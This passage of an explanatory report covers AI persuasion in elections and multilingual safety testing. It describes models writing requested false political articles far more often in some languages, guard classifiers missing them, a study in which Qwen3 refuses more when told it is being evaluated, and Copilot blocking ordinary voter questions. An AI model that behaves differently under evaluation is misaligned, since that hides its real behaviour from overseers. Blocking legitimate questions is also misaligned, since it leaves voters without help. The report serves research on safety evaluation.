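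The order may have done more than remove facts, because it also forbade critical thinking and any argument based on reason. One referee in the peer review file called it "extremely lobotomizing". Chen and colleagues similarly object that a model that may not use facts could get worse at everything else as well. The result shows that a chatbot restricted to metaphors and stories persuades badly, but it doesn't show that each added fact persuades more people.

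Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that second claim. In their *Science* study, nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Of the eight persuasion strategies they tried, telling the model to supply plenty of information worked best. According to Chen and colleagues, this beat a plain request to persuade by 2.3 percentage points. Larger models also persuaded better, gaining about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 50% more effective.

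Vargiu and Nai report that, in the same study, the models that gave the most information were the most convincing and made the most errors. The researchers estimated that combining every technique would shift people's views by an average of 16 points, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start, but these settings also made the chatbot less truthful. A likely reason is that a model asked for one argument can use the best-known fact about a subject, but a model that has to produce 20 will run out of facts it can reproduce reliably and begin to misstate figures or invent them.

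Chen and colleagues copied the information instruction exactly for their first experiment in August 2025, and used information instructions again with newer models in November. The November instructions raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and that of Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7. But they nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0, and lowered that of Gemini 3 from 15.9 to 13.6. Across thousands of conversations, citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people's views changed. Urging people to act, such as by signing a petition or going to a council meeting, had the strongest association. This is probably partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has begun to agree.

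Using facts therefore doesn't reliably make every model more persuasive. Still, the chatbots were on average more persuasive than conventional campaigning. In the August experiment, four slightly older models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. All the participants were in the United States. Newer models have since replaced the ones Chen and colleagues tested, and the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking would hold in another language.

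Lin and colleagues also tested Polish chatbots with other features removed. Some received no information about the participant and made general arguments. Their combined effect was 1.6 points smaller than the standard version's, well within the margin of error. Others were told only to argue for the candidate, without the researchers' advice on being polite, factual and engaging. Their effect was 1.8 points smaller, again within the margin of error. An operator may therefore not need data on Polish voters or much skill in writing instructions.

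Personalisation may matter more for turnout. Trzaskowski's supporters who talked with his standard chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 4.4 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those who talked with Nawrocki's. This difference disappeared when the chatbot didn't personalise its replies. Among Nawrocki's supporters, even the standard chatbot had no clear effect on the stated likelihood of voting.

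### Accuracy in Polish

The Polish chatbots' statements averaged 78.5 out of 100 for accuracy, a little below the Canadian average of about 81. GPT scored 1.2 points higher than DeepSeek in Poland, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between candidates was clearer, with statements for Nawrocki scoring 6.3 points lower than statements for Trzaskowski (about 7.6 points lower for GPT and 5.0 for DeepSeek). In the American experiment, statements for Trump scored 22.5 points lower than statements for Harris.

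A Perplexity AI model that can search the web did the fact-checking. Lin and colleagues compared its ratings of 207 news articles with those of three professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.79, higher than the average correlation of 0.62 among the professionals. About 800 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, also reviewed its verdicts on 80 statements from the American experiment, and on average they agreed with each verdict. But neither check covered statements about Polish politics. If the model finds fewer good sources in Polish, it could miss false statements, or mark true ones as inaccurate because it can't confirm them.

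The chatbot arguing for Nawrocki was less accurate than the one arguing for Trzaskowski but about as persuasive. Lin and colleagues found no association between accuracy and persuasiveness in general. They didn't assign chatbots at random to lie or tell the truth, so other differences between conversations may hide an effect. Still, a voter who can't check a claim during a three-round conversation may find a false figure as convincing as a true one.

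### What happens when a model knows little about the country

Polish politics is well documented in both Polish and English, but a model will have much less information about the parties in a Maltese council election or the candidates for governor in a Hausa-speaking state. If chatbots persuade largely through facts, they could plausibly be either less persuasive or more dangerous in those elections.

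AI persuasion may be weaker outside English because models have too few facts about local candidates to make specific arguments. One sample reply supporting Nawrocki, from a chatbot that could not personalise, promises "real solutions for Polish families, entrepreneurs, and local communities", which would fit almost any candidate in any country. The corresponding reply for Trzaskowski mentions his record on transport and education in Warsaw. A model that knew nothing about a candidate could write only generic replies like the first, and the results for chatbots without facts show that this can work badly.

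On the other hand, the model may not stop when it runs out of facts. A simple calculation separates the two possibilities. Suppose a chatbot makes n factual claims in a conversation and a share a of them is accurate. A voter accepts an accurate claim with probability t and a false one with probability f. The expected number of claims she accepts is

n × [a × t + (1 − a) × f].

If persuasion grows with that number, some made-up figures show what could happen.

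| | n | a | t | f | Claims accepted | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language | 10 | 90% | 60% | 30% | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Small language, chatbot keeps to what it knows | 4 | 90% | 60% | 50% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Small language, chatbot invents the rest | 10 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The cautious chatbot loses more than half of its persuasive force. The inventive one loses almost none, but nearly half of the claims voters accept from it are false. In both small-language rows, f is higher because voters have fewer news reports and fact-checks to compare a claim with.

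That assumption could be wrong for some claims. If a chatbot says a hospital has closed, a voter in a small country may have a cousin there who knows it is open, and one obvious falsehood may make her distrust everything else the chatbot says. She is less likely to know whether it has the right figure for the country's debt. Voters may therefore be less likely to notice invented statistics than invented local events.

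Web search can fill some of the gaps in a model's knowledge. Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write first replies to American participants and compared them with the system used in the experiment, which combined GPT-4o with web search. GPT-4o's average accuracy score was 54 on its own and 66 with search. Search helps only if somebody has published the relevant facts, but an operator can also paste a party's manifesto and a few news articles into the instructions. This takes minutes, and a model can usually use the material even if it is in another language. A model's lack of local knowledge may therefore protect voters more from a careless foreign operator than from a local party.

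Poor wording could still reduce the persuasive effect, as the low scores for Estonian posts in Macko's test suggest. But it isn't clear how much awkward sentences bother readers in a chat, where people also write carelessly, or whether they would bother readers more in a language that foreigners rarely learn.

### How to separate language from country

The experiments by Lin, Hackenburg, Chen and their colleagues did not include any African or South Asian language, or any European language with fewer speakers than Polish. Adding one more country would do little to isolate the effect of language. If a chatbot moved Estonians by 6 points, nobody could tell whether the difference from Poland came from the language, the candidates, the sample or the month of the experiment.

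A better experiment would use people who speak two languages. Most Maltese voters, for instance, can hold a conversation in both Maltese and English. Researchers could assign each participant at random to one of the languages, and then to a chatbot for one party, a chatbot for the other or a neutral conversation about gardening. The model, the instructions, the parties and the week would be the same for everyone. The effect of language would be

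(effect in Maltese) − (effect in English),

with each effect measured against the neutral conversation in the same language. The neutral conversations matter because talking in Maltese might itself change how people feel about a party, especially one that presents itself as the defender of national culture.

If the chatbot did worse in Maltese, the researchers could look for the cause by giving half of the party chatbots in each language a sheet of checked facts about both parties. If the difference between the languages disappeared among those chatbots, the model had probably lacked knowledge or failed to recall it in Maltese. If the difference remained, the Maltese wording could be the cause. To test that, the researchers could replace the conversation with a single message and have a native speaker correct half of the Maltese versions without changing the arguments. Professional fact-checkers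 who speak both languages should judge accuracy, since an AI judge may have the same gaps as the chatbot.

Bilingual people can look up a claim in English, and they may be younger or better educated than people who speak only Maltese. The experiment would therefore show how language affects persuasion among bilingual voters, and researchers would need a separate sample to study people who speak only the smaller language.

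A study could also keep the language the same and compare countries. Romanian speakers in Romania and Moldova could discuss the same question, such as military aid to Ukraine, with the same model in the same week. Any difference in how much the two groups were persuaded would have to come from something other than language, perhaps the news they follow or their trust in AI.

The main obstacle is the number of participants. In Canada, 766 people talked with the standard chatbots, and the estimated effect of 10 points had a standard error of 1.29. Suppose the true effect in Maltese is a fifth smaller, so that the languages differ by 2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this, the difference needs a standard error of about 2/2.8 = 0.71, which means about 0.51 for each language. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so each language needs

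766 × (1.29 / 0.51)² ≈ 5,000 people,

or about 10,000 in total, even before adding the neutral conversations and the fact sheets. In an electorate as small as Malta's, no survey company is likely to have that many people on its books.

Researchers could make the task easier by choosing a subject on which people are still undecided. If the effect and the spread of opinions were the same as among undecided people in Massachusetts, losing a fifth of the effect would mean a drop of about 4.5 points, which a study of roughly 2,500 people could detect. Studying a little-known ballot question instead of a national election would therefore give a small country a realistic chance of finding out whether its language affects how well AI persuades.

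## Do AI systems refuse political deception equally in every language?

AI systems do not refuse political deception equally in every language. When researchers requested the same false news articles in eight languages, a model's compliance rate could vary by more than 30 percentage points between languages. Compliance wasn't always highest in the smallest languages, and a model that seems to comply in a small language sometimes just can't write that language. The newest leading models show little difference between languages on general harms such as theft and weapons, but most of the evidence on political deception comes from older models.

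Testers usually report a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. Interest in comparing this rate across languages grew after 2023. That year, according to Lemofouet and colleagues, researchers found that translating requests into low-resource languages weakened a leading model's safeguards.

### False articles in eight languages

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 440 requests called GlobalLies. They gathered claims that fact-checkers had found false in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries, and turned each into a request for an article. Some requests are plainly political, such as one about a politician who orders foreigners to leave within a week. Others concern invented disease outbreaks or a ban on women driving. They translated every request by hand,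 so each exists in English, Arabic, French, Turkish, Urdu, Farsi, Nepali and Igbo, a language of south-eastern Nigeria.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B received every request for a false article in all eight languages, and native speakers marked whether the model had written the article or refused. Compliance was high even in English, where Llama wrote 68% of the articles about the United States and 69% of those about Nigeria. In Nepali, it wrote more than 97% for every region. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the articles about Cameroon when the request was in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. Refusals therefore provided weak protection in English and almost none in some other languages.

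The exception was Igbo, in which GPT-4o complied less often than in the other languages. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to refuse when its knowledge is poor. Results from another Nigerian language make this plausible. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Aya 101, a multilingual open-weight model, gave harmful replies 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English, but also understood very little Yoruba. In the same study, GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful replies rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. If a model refuses because it understands a language badly, the protection may disappear when its language skills improve.

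Khan and colleagues also checked whether a language's compliance rate depended on its share of a large multilingual collection of web text. They found no significant link, though eight languages are too few to rule one out.

### Lies about different countries

The researchers varied the countries, cities and public figures named in the requests, covering 195 countries, to separate the language of a request from the country it concerned. Llama 3.3 wrote nearly 670,000 replies. It complied with 65.6% of English requests about the United States, 65.9% about the United Kingdom, 82.1% about São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island democracy, and 83.3% about Eswatini.

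Compliance tended to be higher for countries with a lower Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation in English was −0.35, which means that the index accounts for about 12% of the variation between countries (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The fitted line falls by 8.29 percentage points per unit of the index. Between a country at 0.5 and one at 0.9, it predicts a difference of only

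8.29 × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 points,

far less than the 18 points that separate the United States from Eswatini. The correlation was also significant in Arabic, French, Turkish and Igbo, but not in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu. Khan and colleagues didn't compare countries by the size of their electorates, so the result doesn't show that small democracies as such get less protection.

A model may refuse requests about the United States more often because its training data includes more about that country. A request for an article on two cases of Marburg virus is ordinary if the cases are real. To refuse because the story is false, the model needs information about what happened, and it was trained on far more text about an American governor than about a minister in São Tomé.

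Llama complied less often with requests that named a political figure than with requests that named a country, mainly in English and French. The table compares the compliance rates.

| Language of the request | Country | Political figure | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 70.3% | 48.5% | 21.8 |
| English | 77.4% | 57.5% | 19.9 |
| Igbo | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 |
| Arabic | 80.2% | 71.9% | 8.3 |
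| Urdu | 73.9% | 65.9% | 8.0 |
| Turkish | 90.1% | 83.6% | 6.5 |
| Nepali | 81.1% | 77.6% | 3.5 |
| Farsi | 61.6% | 59.8% | 1.8 |

The two kinds of request involve different claims, which might explain some of the difference in refusals within a language. But the claims are the same in all eight languages, so they can't explain why the extra caution about politicians is so much weaker in Turkish or Nepali than in English. This weaker caution probably matters more for elections than the overall refusal rates do, because campaign lies so often name a candidate.

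English had the lowest compliance rates when people graded the replies, but not in this table, where Llama graded its own. Llama had agreed with the human graders about 90% of the time in a check on the first set, but AI graders did worse on Igbo. In Nepali, the human graders found compliance above 97% for every region, while the AI grading puts it between 73% and 87% depending on the country. Grading errors or the altered requests may have caused that drop, so a difference of a few points between two languages means little.

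Both models also date from 2024, so GlobalLies says more about how safeguards can fail than about how today's leading models behave.

### A study that found no gap

*Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with requests for disinformation about equally often in English, Spanish and Hindi. Several of the models tested complied more than 80% of the time in all three languages.

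The choice of languages probably explains part of the contrast with GlobalLies. Spanish is among the languages with the most text online, and Hindi, though well behind it, has much more than Nepali or Igbo. High compliance in English also leaves little room for a gap. If a model writes 85% of the false posts requested in English, its compliance rate in another language can be at most 15 points higher.

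The two studies also differ in that Khan and colleagues requested the same lies in every language, while Cuevas and colleagues used claims that had circulated in each place, so their Hindi requests concerned India and their Spanish requests concerned the United States. Local claims are more realistic, but a model might more easily recognise one set as false, which could hide a real effect of language or create a false one. Both studies found that GPT-4o usually complied in English.

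### Guard classifiers

A model's own refusal is only one safeguard. Developers can also run a guard classifier, a separate model that labels requests or outputs as safe or unsafe, and block whatever it flags. Khan and colleagues put the requests for all 195 countries through three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight classifier. These are the shares it flagged as unsafe:

| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
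|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 5.0% | 46.7% |
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 0.2% | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| French | 1.5% | 8.3% | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 0.2% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Llama Guard 3 improved greatly because Meta had added a defamation category. The share it flagged rose by 36.5 percentage points in English but by only 6.7 in Igbo. The classifier did better in Urdu and Arabic than in English, and equally well in Nepali, so it did not simply fail outside the big languages. Khan and colleagues think it had too little Igbo training data.

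The classifier still missed more than half of the English requests. One asked for an article claiming that the number of full-time jobs fell throughout Joe Biden's presidency, which defames no specific person and fits none of the classifier's other categories. A higher detection rate would not necessarily mean a better classifier. All of these requests contained false claims, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% and be useless to a newspaper.

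The problem persists in newer systems. *AfriGuard* (2026), a test with requests in African languages, found that models with stronger safety in English often had larger safety gaps between English and the African languages. Closed commercial models made far fewer errors than the guard classifiers and open models.

Khan and colleagues also tried another safeguard, having Llama search the web for evidence before it decided whether to write an article. This cut false articles by up to 53%, but it also stopped the model from writing many true ones, because the system often treated a claim as false when it couldn't find confirmation. In a country with few online news sources, the model might refuse to help a reporter write up an event from that morning. Searches tended to work best in the language of the country concerned, and accuracy in Igbo stayed low.

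### Replies that neither refuse nor comply

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Besides "refused" and "complied", it used a third label for replies that were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, since these fit neither of the other two.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
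|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Counting every reply except a refusal as compliance would give Llama a compliance rate of 93% in Somali, nearly eight times the figure in the table. Of the 30 replies that Dahir counted as compliance, only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all of them from Gemma.

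The models did little better with harmless requests. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of 50 such requests in Somali, and no other model exceeded 2%, so a propagandist would have got almost nothing from them. Misinformation had the smallest gap in refusals of the seven categories, at 53 points on average, though it covered only 15 requests. Llama refused almost no harmful requests in Somali, but it could not yet write the language. The results suggest that a later model with the same weak safeguards and better Somali would be more dangerous.

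### How far the graders can be trusted

Few research teams have native speakers of ten languages, so an AI system often grades the models' responses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) examined how well this works. Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere translated over 6,000 requests and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. People then reviewed the AI grades.

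Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, though all were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. For requests that threatened someone's privacy, results were worse in English than in the other languages.

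The AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, disagreement was no higher than 5%. Japanese has abundant text online, so having a lot of text in a language doesn't guarantee a reliable grader. Many of the disputed replies opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway, and the grader judged them by the warning. Grading errors this common can hide the entire difference in refusal rates between two languages.

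The institutes tested models on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. They had no category for political persuasion or election falsehoods. A model that reliably refuses to explain money laundering may still write a false story about a candidate, so their result is at best indirect evidence about political deception.

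Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) included political requests in *IndicSafe*. They wrote 500 requests about South Asian society, had native speakers translate them into 12 languages of the region, and gave them to ten models. Forty-five fall under political manipulation, which covers misinformation about politicians and incitement against groups. GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. In the political and religious categories, more than 60% of the replies were either unsafe or refusals. This figure does not measure how often the models failed, because refusing is often the right response. The paper also does not break down the political results by language.

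Its best-known figure is that all 12 versions of a request received the same label only 12.8% of the time. Twelve-way agreement is a demanding standard, though. If each version independently had an 84% chance of receiving the usual label, all 12 would match in only

0.84¹² ≈ 12%

of cases. The labels also overlap, since the definition of a safe reply includes an appropriate refusal. Two languages can therefore count as disagreeing when the model refused in both.

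Llama 3.3 was still strikingly inconsistent on one request, which asked how to circulate rumours of rigged elections in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Its replies in 12 languages were split evenly across the four labels, with three languages under each.

A test can also mislead if a model behaves differently when the prompt identifies it as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared how often models refused harmful requests when the prompt suggested ordinary use and when it suggested an evaluation. With the ordinary-use cue, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B refused 80.9% in English and 63.8% in Kannada, a language of southern India. When the prompt explicitly announced an evaluation, the figures rose to 91.5% and 88.9%, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to less than 3. Someone who tested Qwen3 with an obvious safety exam could therefore conclude that it treats the two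 languages almost equally. Google's Gemma 3 27B refused more often in Kannada than in English under both cues.

### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

If a model refuses a harmful request in English but carries it out in Yoruba, it may have failed to detect the harm in the Yoruba version, or it may have detected the harm internally without this triggering a refusal. In the first case the model needs to learn more Yoruba, while in the second it may only need an adjustment.

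Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied the internals of three small open-weight models. Averaged across the models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource languages. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished between harmful and harmless requests.

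As a model processes a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful requests in the high-resource languages, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that points from harmless towards harmful. Every new request then gets a harmfulness score,

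s = h · v,

which is higher the further its list of numbers lies in that direction.

In low-resource languages, the models usually scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones, which suggests they did not miss the harm. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of outscoring a harmless one, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower overall than they did in high-resource languages. In a made-up example, a model might refuse requests that score above 5. If harmful requests score about 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, and harmless ones score about 2 and 0, the model refuses the harmful requests only in English, even though the Yoruba scores also separate the two kinds clearly.

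When the researchers strengthened the models' internal harmfulness signal, the models refused many of the harmful requests they had previously failed to refuse, though lower-resource languages needed a larger increase. The researchers then developed a method that strengthens the signal only for requests it classifies as harmful. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, the models' refusal rate for harmful requests exceeded that for harmless ones by 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two existing methods. For some languages and models, though, the signal only weakly separated harmful from harmless requests to begin with, so strengthening it may not be enough.

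Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, reported results that fit the other explanation better. Ivanova measured one model's compliance with harmful requests and how cleanly its internal representations separated those requests from harmless ones. The model was Qwen2.5 14B. A separation score of 1 means the harmful and harmless requests form two tight, distinct groups, and 0 means the groups overlap.

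| Language | Compliance | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Separation is poor in the languages where the model complies most often. Adding the English refusal signal cut compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 43% in Tajik and 41% in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The model did have a signal related to refusal in Bashkir, but it peaked in later layers than the English signal did.

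The findings can be reconciled because Ivanova's measure compares whole lists of numbers, which also reflect topic and wording, while Aziz and colleagues looked along a single direction. Two groups can overlap in most respects and still differ along one direction. Most likely, many languages have a usable signal that is too weak to trigger refusals, and in the weakest languages the signal is poor. The Bashkir and Tajik figures deserve some caution because Ivanova translated the requests by machine and counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, which can include many nonsensical replies, as Dahir's Somali results show.

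Neither experiment focused on elections, and models may fail to refuse political lies for another reason. One request in Ivanova's set openly asks for a defamatory article about an American president, so a model can detect the harm from the wording. The GlobalLies requests mostly just state a claim. A model could be excellent at detecting harmful language in Yoruba and still write that a Nigerian governor has resigned, because it lacks the information to tell that the claim is false. Up-to-date knowledge of Nigerian politics might fix that, whereas safety training in Yoruba wouldn't.

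### Newer models

For general harms, the gap between languages has nearly closed in most leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, and compared the rate of unsafe replies in three lower-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The rate in the lower-resource languages was 0.2 points lower for GPT-5.2 and 0.3 points lower for Claude Opus 4.5, but 2.8 points higher for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The last two matter to elections because anyone can download them.

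Some models are less safe in English than in other languages. Using the same set of requests, Zhang, Patel and colleagues found this in 22 of 61 model configurations (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, 2026). Many of these are the same model with different settings for randomness, and 16 of the 22 belong to xAI's Grok family. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In a check of the low-resource languages, only about 2% of Grok's safe replies were safe because it failed to understand the request, so incomprehension doesn't explain the difference. Translation quality also had little to do with the differences between languages, apart from a few badly mistranslated requests.

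Recent results on politics are harder to compare by language. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scored each reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. These are some of the average scores across the four languages:

| Model | Political persuasion | Deterring people from taking part in democracy | False information |
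|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Large | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The differences between models here are far larger than the differences between languages in most of the tests above. Several models readily wrote persuasive political material but refused to discourage people from taking part in elections, perhaps because developers see persuasion as a normal part of politics. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 in every category, but only because the companies' filters blocked each request before it reached the model.

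The benchmark gives separate scores for English, but only for all risks combined. Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the larger drops, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across the four languages. Since English makes up a quarter of the requests, the average for the other three must be about

(4 × 0.53 − 0.65) / 3 = 0.49,

a gap of 16 points instead of the 12 that the published figures suggest at first sight. Most of the other models changed less, and two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher once the other languages were included. All four languages are large, so the benchmark offers no evidence about Somali, Igbo or Estonian.

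### What developers publish about election misuse

Developers can test their own models, including filters, before an election. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test of 600 requests, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for help with campaign material. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, making one mistake.

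In longer simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time. The company also tested whether models could plan and run such an operation on their own. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable model, completed more than half the tasks. The models therefore already had abilities that their refusals kept people from using, and speakers of any language in which those refusals are weaker would be more exposed to such operations.

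Anthropic does not split any of these results by language or say which languages the requests were in. An excellent total can conceal a lot about a small language. Suppose that 2% of the 300 harmful requests, or six, were in Estonian, and that the model handled all six correctly. If it really failed on 39% of such requests in Estonian, the chance of six correct replies in a row would still be

0.61⁶ ≈ 5%.

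A developer would need to test hundreds of requests in Estonian, and have Estonian speakers check the replies, to rule out a failure rate of even 1 or 2%.

AI developers have begun to acknowledge the problem for weapons and cyberattacks. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that safety training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. It adds that nobody yet knows whether failures in other languages come from the models, the classifiers around them or both, and recommends testing the two separately. It also advises developers to report results for each language and type of harm, and to validate AI graders in every language before relying on them. Applied to political deception, the same practices would let an election authority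 in Tallinn see how well a model's safeguards work in Estonian.

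## Do chatbots treat voters' questions alike in every language?

A voter who asks a chatbot when the polls close, or what a party plans to do about rents, may get a different answer in a different language, or no answer at all. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot blocked nearly every election question in English but answered most of them in Greek. The best current models are much more consistent across languages, at least in the languages researchers have compared. But through several generations of models, answers about a government have tended to be more favorable in the language of a country where the state controls the press. Unlike the refusal tests above, which involve malicious users, these differences can affect anyone who asks a question.

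### Election questions that Copilot blocked

In spring 2024, the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* and a group of researchers found that Copilot would write propaganda for the coming European Parliament election. Microsoft promised safeguards, and in May it apparently added a filter that stopped Copilot from answering prompts about elections. The filter also blocked ordinary questions. Users whose prompts were blocked saw a standard message that pointed them to Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

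In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) measured how often Copilot blocked election questions in ten languages. They wrote 100 questions that a citizen might ask, half about the 2024 European election and half about that year's American presidential election. They used Google Translate to put the questions into nine more languages, had native speakers check the translations, and used a program to ask Copilot each version twice, for 2,000 queries in total. Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. For the American election, it blocked 96% in English and only 20% in German.

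Copilot blocked fewer questions in German than in Polish, even though German has far more speakers and online text. Neglect of smaller languages might explain the Greek figure, but not the difference between German and Polish. The researchers could not tell whether Microsoft lacked data, made a technical mistake or chose these settings.

The share of questions blocked sometimes depended on the election as well. On 20 pairs of questions that differed in little more than the name of the election, Copilot blocked 45% of the Dutch questions about the American election but 25% of those about the European one, in which Dutch voters could vote. A filter built around English terms might recognise American names in a Dutch sentence, but that wouldn't explain why Copilot blocked so few German questions about the American election.

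How often chatbots answered varied as much by company as by language. In a smaller test with questions typed by hand in five languages, Google's Gemini answered only 2% of them, while OpenAI's ChatGPT blocked very few. One of ChatGPT's answers was that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, although Belgium and Luxembourg both do.

A blocked question can't produce a mistake like that, but it doesn't tell a first-time voter where to register either. Suppose a chatbot blocks a share b of questions, and a share a of its answers is correct. Out of 100 questions, it gives

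100 × (1 − b) × a correct answers and 100 × (1 − b) × (1 − a) wrong ones.

If 90% of answers are correct in both languages, Copilot's English filter lets through about 6 correct answers and 1 wrong one, while its Greek filter lets through about 69 correct and 8 wrong. If only 60% of the Greek answers are correct, the Greek figures become 46 correct and 31 wrong. Greek speakers get eleven times as many answers in either case, but whether that helps them depends on how many are correct. The audit counted how often Copilot blocked answers but not how often it made errors, so it doesn't show whether English or Greek speakers were better served.

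Stanusch and colleagues favour strict blocking until companies have better safeguards. Blocking is easiest to defend for questions that an official website can answer, such as the date of an election, and harder when a voter wants to compare five parties on housing and would otherwise have to read five manifestos.

Three months later, the researchers repeated 50 of the European questions in four languages. Blocking had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was also near 30% in Dutch and Romanian. Copilot had become consistent across these languages, mainly by blocking less in those where it had blocked most. The 93% and 23% figures therefore describe one product over a few months in 2024.

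### The same referendum in four languages

By 2026, researchers could study the answers themselves. Switzerland is a convenient place to do this because the government publishes a booklet about every referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums from 2021 to 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. These are the results for the two most consistent models and the two least consistent:

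| Model | Same vote in all four languages | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 changed its vote on one referendum out of 48, while Mistral changed its vote on half of them. Mistral refused to vote on 42% of the Romansh summaries, so its 82% approval rate in Romansh is based on only about 28 answers. But even if every refusal counted as a no, it would have approved 48% of the proposals in Romansh and 17% in German.

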